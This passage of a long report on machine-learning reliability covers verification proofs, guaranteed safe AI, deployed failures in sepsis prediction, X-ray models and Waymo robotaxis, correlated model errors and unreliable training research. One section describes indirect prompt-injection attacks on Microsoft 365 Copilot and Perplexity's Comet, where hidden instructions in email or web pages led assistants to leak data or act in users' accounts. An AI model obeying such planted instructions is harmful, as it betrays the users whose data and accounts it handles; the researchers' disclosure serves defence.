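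At 2/255, slow verification matters more. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one has more undecided pictures. If all of those were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network. Kaulen could not tell from these results which network is more robust.

### Rules that people can write down

Proofs are most useful when people can state exactly what a network must do. ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, is the standard example. It uses 45 small networks with 300 switching units each. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and their five outputs score possible advice, such as a strong left turn. One of the rules that Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 forbids the network from reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead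 and approaching. Each rule covers a range of distances, angles and speeds, so the proof doesn't depend on a list of test cases.

The competition includes 186 combinations of these networks and rules. In 2017, some took days to check and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the network follows the rule in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total. A developer can then decide whether the network or the rule is at fault.

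Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part. Its rules require, for instance, that the estimate stay within a given range when the sensor readings stay within theirs. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, finding 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

No comparable rule exists for recognising pedestrians. A verifier can prove that a network's label stays the same near a given photograph, but Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list all the photographs for which this should hold. If a car instead ran the verifier on each new picture, the proof would show only that the label is stable, because nobody has supplied the correct one, and a network that labelled everything "pedestrian" would always pass.

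Some researchers use another network to describe the set of pictures. In one group of competition problems, one network generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance and a second network estimates the distance. The verifier checks that the estimate matches the chosen distance for every setting of five inputs. This covers far more realistic changes than a limit on each pixel, but only for pictures the generator can produce. Another group covers real camera movements by calculating how a room would look from each position, but the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

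### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending proofs from single networks to whole AI systems, in a programme they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit. For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how aircraft move and how pilots respond to advice, and the specification would require a minimum distance between aircraft.

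A large model could write a program or a plan, and the verifier could check that output instead of the model itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among several research directions for safety by design, along with building large systems from smaller verified parts. It also notes a limit to turning learned skills into verified code. For example, a physicist could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognise their mother. The approach may therefore work best for tasks like ACAS Xu, while pedestrian recognition may still depend on networks without a proof.

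Critics object mainly to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a proof concerns symbols, not physical things, so it cannot be more reliable than the model and measurements behind it. A proof that two aircraft never collide no longer applies if a pilot reacts in a way the model excludes. Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that critics can check the specifics of a written model. This reply is convincing where people understand the physics well, but weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how they would respond.

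*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises the more general objection that any sound proof system has limits that no amount of computing power can remove, because some individual cases contain more information than the proof system can capture. These limits do not defeat the programme. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can still prove that particular programs do. Developers can likewise use only AI systems for which a safety proof exists. They may lose useful systems that are safe but unprovable, and the theorem does not show how many.

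Writing specifications is a more immediate obstacle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents that use language models, covers attempts to translate ordinary instructions into formal rules automatically. The translations are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a user may ask an agent never to pay more than €500 to one supplier, and the translation may limit each payment instead of the total. A verifier could then prove that the agent obeys the formal rule even if it pays the supplier €400 ten times.

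The survey found that only systems that check an agent's actions as it runs have reached commercial use. Their guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time, so steps that look harmless could still add up to a harmful result. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, checks stopped most individual unsafe actions but did not reliably lead to safe completion of the whole task.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also hope that AI systems will do much of the work of building models and finding proofs. Vibecheck placed second in the competition with no recorded wrong results, which is some evidence that AI systems can already help build verifiers. But the competition supplied every specification in advance, so it did not test whether an AI system can write one that expresses what people want.

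## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Hospitals, taxi fleets and software companies use machine-learning systems on inputs that no experimenter selected. Their records show which failures happen in practice but rarely establish the cause as an experiment can, because a new hospital or a stormy evening changes many conditions at once.

### A sepsis alarm in an unfamiliar hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, supplies hospitals with a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's record and alerts staff when the score is high. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on past records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan.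 Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The researchers left out scores calculated after a clinician had already intervened, because a warning is of little use by then.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.63. Epic had reported a figure between 0.76 and 0.83 in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

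Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model flagged 33% of hospital stays with sepsis and raised no alert in 83% of those without it. In 1,000 stays, 70 would involve sepsis. The model would flag about 23 of them and miss 47. It would also raise about 158 false alarms, so roughly seven of every eight alerts would be false.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, by Jercich, notes that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Some of the gap between the study's 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore comes from the difference in definitions, but the study does not show how much.

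*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, by Malcom, describes a later comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters that gives better evidence of distribution shift. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An AUC does not depend directly on how common sepsis is, so the likelier reason is that very ill patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to tell those with sepsis from those without it.

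### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

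Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set, because X-rays from Mount Sinai were much more likely than the others to show pneumonia. This shortcut was easy to learn, since a network trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal letters that technicians place beside the patient.

In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found similar shortcuts in networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Research datasets often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. The networks therefore relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on the position of the patient's shoulders, and they did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. Both studies tested research models, so they show a risk for medical products but do not record harm to any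 patient.

In 2025 Lee, Dai and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States with recall records. Sixty of the devices were recalled a total of 182 times, and about 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. But a recall notice may describe a wrong reading without establishing whether a new kind of patient, a programming mistake or a faulty sensor caused it.

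Medical chatbots that do well in tests may do worse when ordinary people use them. In a randomised trial that Bean and colleagues first reported in 2025, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read medical scenarios and judged what was wrong and what to do about it. Language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group without them. Users often left out details or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the models' answers. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but giving a model a complete case history still does not test how well it works in conversation with a patient.

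### Robotaxis in floods and roadworks

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in several American cities. When it finds a safety defect in its software, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it has already fixed every car with a remote update. Waymo writes the technical explanation in these reports itself.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 self-driving Waymo vehicles that could drive past a stopped school bus while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and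 no collisions. It corrected the software in all the cars between 5 and 17 November 2025.

A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November. The correction could still have reduced the rate of incidents, since the fault had been widely deployed for only about two months before then and the following school year was much longer. For example, 12 incidents a month for two months followed by 3 a month for nine months would give 24 before the correction and 27 after it, even though the monthly rate fell by three quarters. NHTSA's notice gives neither the number of incidents nor the miles driven.

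At least one of the later incidents had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

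An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The resulting recall covers 3,791 vehicles. While Waymo worked on a permanent repair, it changed the cars' maps and added weather controls to keep them off fast roads that might flood.

Later in May 2026, Waymo cars got stuck again in Atlanta. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo said the streets had flooded before the weather service issued an advisory, one of the signals the company monitors. A journalist's taxi got stuck three times on one ride, and a company agent had to reverse it out of the water twice. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports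 that Waymo paused its service in that city in November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and blocked traffic. Restricting where and when a system runs can keep its inputs close to those it was built for, but only if the operator learns in time that conditions have changed.

Waymo's construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned roadworks six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that either the cars did not recognise the roadworks, or the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company updated the cars to address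 both possible causes, made them slow down when they detected possible roadworks, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department did so because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, even after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states.

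These histories resemble the repairs to KataGo, which stopped known attacks while variations still worked. The comparison is limited because nobody searched for the scenes that the cars handled badly, and regulators have yet to establish whether the later events had the same causes as the earlier ones. Failure to recognise an unusual scene explains only part of what happened, since the car in the first flood detected the water and the cars that passed school buses had often stopped for them.

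### A fleet that crashes less than people do

Several comparisons nevertheless find that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the company's federally reported crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles with published crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years.

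In a third comparison, Di Lillo and colleagues from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. They adjusted the human claim rate to the postal areas where Waymo drove. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results.

| Comparison | Who counted | Measure | Reduction against human drivers |
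|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | Waymo | police-reported crashes | 55% |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | Waymo | crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | Swiss Re and Waymo | property-damage claims | 88% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | Swiss Re and Waymo | bodily-injury claims | 92% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | insurers' research institute | crashes serious enough for a police report | 68% |

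Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims even when compared with newer cars that have driver-assistance features, which are a harder standard. Claims are useful evidence because other people file them, whereas operators write the federal crash reports. The institute's result is more credible because its researchers do not work for Waymo, though they too needed mileage supplied by the company.

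Injury figures somewhat overstate the safety of driverless cars, because many of the cars have no one inside to be injured. Jang found that 52.1% of driverless cars in reported crashes had no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28.1% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 65.6% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their injury rate rose to 43.8%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Property-damage claims and police reports are largely unaffected by whether a car is empty, and they also show large reductions for driverless cars.

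Jang's own study compares types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal. Jang used a language model to classify most crash types from written accounts, and its classifications matched the structured records only 74.4% of the time. The rear-end result, however, comes directly from the structured records.

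This evidence doesn't settle whether driverless cars have a higher or lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, and the death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles of human driving would lead to two or three deaths, which is too few to reliably measure even a halving of the risk.

A low crash rate is compatible with repeated failures in construction zones. The rate is averaged over all miles, most of them on ordinary streets, and a car that stops in floodwater or enters an empty closed lane may not hit anything. The fleet also has several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, remote assistants and a company that can stop service within hours, all of which a single network in an experiment lacks. These comparisons therefore measure how dependable the whole operation is, which may change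 if a company expands to new roads or removes some of this support.

The trend in crashes also depends on whether they are counted in total or per mile. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data shows crashes per million miles falling.

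### Instructions hidden in email and web pages

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a critical flaw that allowed indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs had shown that an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked an unrelated question, the assistant could retrieve that email and follow the instructions, passing internal information to the sender. The employee did not have to open the message or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

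Two months later, the browser maker Brave described a similar weakness in Perplexity's Comet, a rival browser with a built-in assistant. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, the assistant could follow commands hidden in a comment on that page and act in the user's other accounts. Perplexity issued a fix within days, but Brave found it incomplete. After another fix, Brave reported that some of the problem remained.

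These cases show that the attacks in the experiments also work on products people use. Researchers staged both as demonstrations, so they are little evidence of how often criminals succeed. Real thefts could be hard to find, since the assistant reads files it is allowed to read and the victim may see an ordinary answer. Companies also decide what to publish about such thefts.

### Failures that many systems share

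Seven Waymo cars that drove into the same roadworks on one night were running the same software. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one. A company can try to avoid such shared mistakes by buying systems from different suppliers, but a November 2026 report by the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group questions whether that works.

Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) describes the two mechanisms in the report. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so a single breakdown affects all of them. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar training data, designs or decision rules. Correlation is harder to notice because no single breakdown connects the cases, and a pattern may emerge only once many unrelated companies face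 similar complaints or lawsuits.

Shared errors could make one system a much less reliable check on another. If two systems each give a wrong answer in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If they share half their errors, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times as often.

The report does not measure this overlap. It draws on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, and 36 of the interviewees were Zurich executives. Zurich commissioned the study, as Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* notes, and an insurer has a commercial interest in how its customers see such risks. The interviews are good evidence of what worries insurers but only weakly indicate how often independent systems fail together.

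Goel and colleagues did measure overlap, in a 2025 study of more than 130 language models that The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes* describes. They had to allow for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of questions. A simplified version of the researchers' measure is

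(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, the value is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

The researchers found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models with similar errors, even after accounting for differences in quality. Shared training data could explain the growing similarity, but so could faulty test labels like those that Northcutt and colleagues found. As models improve, mislabeled questions may make up a growing share of the ones they get wrong, and every good model would then be marked wrong on the same questions.

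Uneven ability could also produce shared failures. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, describes AI capabilities as "jagged". For example, according to IBM (2026), leading systems solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but struggle to count objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from simple errors in long tasks. Picture questions also caused most of the errors in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, which fits this pattern. If models from different companies have the same weaknesses, using one to check another will help least on the tasks they are worst at.

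### Missing reports and unknown totals

Nobody knows how many failures occur. The corporate insurer Allianz Commercial believes that the published cases are only a small fraction of the total, according to cash.ch's *KI-bedingte Schäden wachsen laut Allianz rasant*. The same article cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology count of 453 cases of harm from AI in 2025, 50% more than the year before. The count could rise that much without any change in reliability if people used AI systems 50% more, or if journalists reported on them more.

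Federal crash reports are much more complete because operators have to file them, but the operators choose the wording. Jang found that 46.3% of crashes whose structured records named a police agency had written accounts that gave no hint of police involvement and read like crashes too minor for a police report. The language model's classifications of the accounts also tended to reflect the accounts' point of view. The point of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Searches that rely on the wording of incident reports will have the same gaps.

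These records agree most clearly with the experiments on new sources of data. A sepsis model or an X-ray network can do well on familiar patients and much worse elsewhere. The records differ from the experiments in where many failures begin. Most experiments test a single network on a single input, but in the Austin school bus case, a car stopped correctly and a person then gave the wrong answer to a question. Testing each component alone would miss this kind of failure. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, told the company's magazine that failures now tend to happen between components rather than inside any single model.

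None of the accidents described here involved an invisible change to a picture. Attackers may have easier methods, as Gilmer and Apruzzese and their colleagues argued. The absence of such attacks from the records is weak evidence that they never happen, because an investigator who sees a wrong answer and a picture that looks ordinary would probably record an ordinary mistake.

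## How models are designed and trained: the evidence for trial and error

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received a prize for a ten-year-old paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi argued in his acceptance talk that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he granted that alchemists had discovered metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, and that machine learning produced things that worked. But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and later scientists had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi did not want health care and public debate to depend on systems built in this way.

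Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the charge was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years on the grounds that nobody could guarantee training would converge, although the networks often worked. He compared preferring methods because they have a theory to looking for car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

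The two sides were closer than this suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) objected to "trying things until they work" and explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, controlled like those of physicists. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods speed up progress, but said that newcomers had no simple experiments or theorems to learn from. LeCun doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would be found, since even the motion of three bodies under gravity has no general formula. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* argued that theorists who want to map a field may sensibly start with the easy cases.

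Evidence for Rahimi's side would include widely used methods whose explanations are false, and improvements that disappear in a controlled comparison. LeCun's side would gain support if methods kept working in new settings before anyone could explain them, and if a theory eventually followed. His historical examples show that theory often comes late, but they don't show that the devices were reliable in the meantime, since steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century.

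### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015, and it soon became a standard part of image networks. During training, the computer collects the values z that a unit produces for all the examples in a batch. It subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ:

(z − μ) / σ

Normalizing the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies each result by one learned number and adds another. Networks with normalization train faster and tolerate a wider range of learning rates.

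Ioffe and Szegedy said batch normalization helps by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layer before it, and those outputs change whenever the earlier layer's weights change. Keeping the mean and spread of the outputs steady should therefore make learning easier.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by adding random noise after each normalisation step, with a mean and spread that changed at every update. This made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one with none. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalisation stopped it from learning at all.

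They also tried a broader definition of the shift, which measures how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers update. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation were often less stable than networks without it. They argue that the method helps by making the loss smoother, so that a gradient stays accurate over a longer step. Early in training, gradients along such a step changed almost a hundred times less with batch normalisation.

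The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation because the benefit remained when the supposed cause was removed. The evidence that smoothness explains the benefit is less direct. Other ways of normalising the values gave similar smoothness and similar gains, but they might all share some other property that produces the gains. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposes instead that the method helps by separating the length of a unit's list of weights from its direction.

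More than 6,000 papers had cited batch normalisation by the time of this experiment. Believing the wrong explanation did little harm to developers who used the method, because they could measure its benefit directly, and this supports LeCun's view. But researchers who relied on that explanation to design a better method would have been trying to reduce the wrong quantity.

### Comparisons that give each method an equal chance

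The inventors of a new method usually publish the first evidence that it beats an older one, and they have an incentive to tune the new method more carefully. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues compared several kinds of generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Given the same budget for hyperparameter search, none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. Most reached similar scores after enough tuning and restarts.

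Henderson and colleagues found in 2017 that differences due to chance alone can look like progress in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They trained one algorithm ten times with the same settings, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that they seemed to come from two different algorithms. Different programmers' versions of the same algorithm also performed very differently. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore separates two requirements: a repeated experiment should give similar numbers, and its conclusion should still hold in a different setting.

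Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase. The baseline had 223 million weights, and each variant roughly matched it in either number of weights or amount of computation. Most changes did not meaningfully improve the model. The Universal Transformer, for example, had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the ordinary transformer at the same point in training, although its inventors had reported better results.

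Most of the changes that did help were minor, added weights, made the model slower, or came from researchers who had used the same code. The last group suggests that an improvement can depend on programming details that no paper mentions. The failures could also have come from mistakes in rebuilding the methods, so the team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

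Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed to find changes that help without retuning. A method that needs a different learning rate would perform worse in this test than it would after retuning. Their results therefore show that most changes do not help without retuning, but leave open whether they could help with it.

### Improvements that luck can produce

Suppose a developer tries 50 changes to a model and none has any effect. Because of the random seed, scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant looks

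2.25 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7 points

better than the original. There is even a 91% chance that at least one variant appears to gain half a point or more. If the developer publishes the winner and leaves out the other 49, readers see a respectable improvement.

Retraining the best-scoring variant with new seeds exposes the error, because a useless variant has an expected gain of zero in the new runs. Averaging five runs of every variant would also help, but it takes five times as much compute, and the best useless variant would still appear to gain 0.3 points. Large models can be too expensive to train even twice, so retraining is least practical for the models on which mistakes cost the most.

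*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer changes to a language model with 1.2 billion weights and scored each version by its average accuracy on 12 tasks. Scores from three runs of the unchanged model had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so the best of 19 useless changes would typically appear to gain 0.4 points by chance. The best change, Softpick, gained 0.9 points. It alters attention, the step that determines how much a transformer uses each earlier word, so that unimportant words have no influence.

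Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. After correcting for the number of tests, Zhao and colleagues count two of these gains as real. Even two may be too many, because they treat a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. They also trained Softpick three times, and comparing those runs with the three baseline runs gives p = 0.0053, the probability of so large a difference by chance. Multiplying this by 19, the simplest correction for 19 tests, gives 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05.

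The other apparent success, HybridNorm, failed when the researchers tested it at 3 billion weights. In all three training runs, the calculations broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The ranking of the remaining promising changes at 3 billion weights also bore little relation to their ranking at 1.2 billion. This limits how much a developer can learn from trials on small models.

A low loss did not guarantee good answers either. One variant's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy on the tasks was 16 points lower. Differences that large far exceed the scatter, so the study gives stronger evidence of which changes do harm than of which help. Like Narang and colleagues, the team used one set of hyperparameters for every change, so some of the failures might disappear with tuning.

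### Faster training, claimed and remeasured

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most language models use AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's change based on that weight's recent gradients. Several newer optimisers are claimed to be up to twice as fast as AdamW. A speed-up of 1.4 means AdamW would need 1.4 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss.

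Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers equally thoroughly. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped.

| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Remeasured, up to 0.52 billion weights | Remeasured, 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
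| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |

The figure of 1.2 is an average for all the optimisers that adjust each weight separately, such as Mars and Cautious AdamW. Muon and Soap treat a layer's weights as a matrix.

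Poorly tuned baselines explain much of the difference. Many earlier papers took their AdamW settings from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, as large a gain as was claimed for most of the new optimisers. Using the same settings for AdamW and a new optimiser would also be unfair, because their best settings can differ. Lion, one of the new optimisers, worked best with a weight decay (a slight shrinking of all weights at each step) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

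Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with fully shuffled data.

Semenov and colleagues published another careful comparison at about the same time, which ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that the two teams disagree mainly because Semenov's team used much smaller batches in its most thoroughly tuned experiments. If so, each ranking may hold only for the hardware its team used.

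Later work also challenged the finding that the gains shrink as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used a theoretical rule to adjust the settings to each model's size and found speed-ups of around 1.4 times in models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a modified Muon was still 20 to 30% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. The modified version also reached a lower loss at 8 billion weights, but the developers chose the settings for that comparison by hand.

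Researchers have not revived the exaggerated claims of a twofold gain. But the follow-ups show that a retest's results depend on tuning as much as the original results did, so researchers also have to find by experiment what counts as "equal tuning".

### Logs of long training runs

Published results rarely mention what went wrong during training. Meta made an exception in 2022 when it released the logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. In about two months, engineers restarted training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. When the loss suddenly rose instead of falling, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but progress stalled and they switched back.

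For Llama 3, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused or probably caused 78% of them. These failures show how hard it is to keep so many machines running, but they are little evidence of whether anyone understands how models learn. Meta also reported that sudden rises in the loss were rare and never required intervention. Two years after OPT, Meta's engineers had a far more stable training recipe, which came largely from experience with earlier models.

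*The Smol Training Playbook*, published by Hugging Face in 2025, describes in more detail the development of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The model's developers ran more than 100 preliminary experiments, changing one part of the design at a time. These experiments and later debugging took more than half as much chip time as the main training run.

About a trillion tokens into that run, the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The developers had spread each layer's weights over several chips, and a programming error gave every chip the same random seed, so parts of the network that should have started with different weights started as copies. The developers fixed the error and began again.

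Fixing this error required no theory of learning, but a better theory might have revealed it earlier. The loss had looked normal, so the developers noticed the problem only because they had an older model for comparison. Similarly, one of the examples of mysterious instability in Rahimi and Recht's talk turned out to be a bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero. Without a prediction of what should happen, it is hard to tell a mistake in the program from a property of the method.

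### Why one change disturbs the rest

Ordinary programs consist of parts with separate jobs, so a programmer can often correct one without changing the others. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that learned systems lack this separation, a problem they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The "technical debt" in the title is a programmer's term for the future work that a quick solution creates.

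Suppose a model estimates a temperature as a weighted average of two equally accurate thermometers. Training gives each a weight of 0.5. An engineer then replaces one with a better instrument, whose random errors are half as large. The best weights are now 0.8 for the new thermometer and 0.2 for the old one, even though the old one has not changed. The improvement makes the estimate depend more on one thermometer, so if the new one later sticks at a reading 10 degrees too high, the estimate is wrong by 8 degrees instead of 5.

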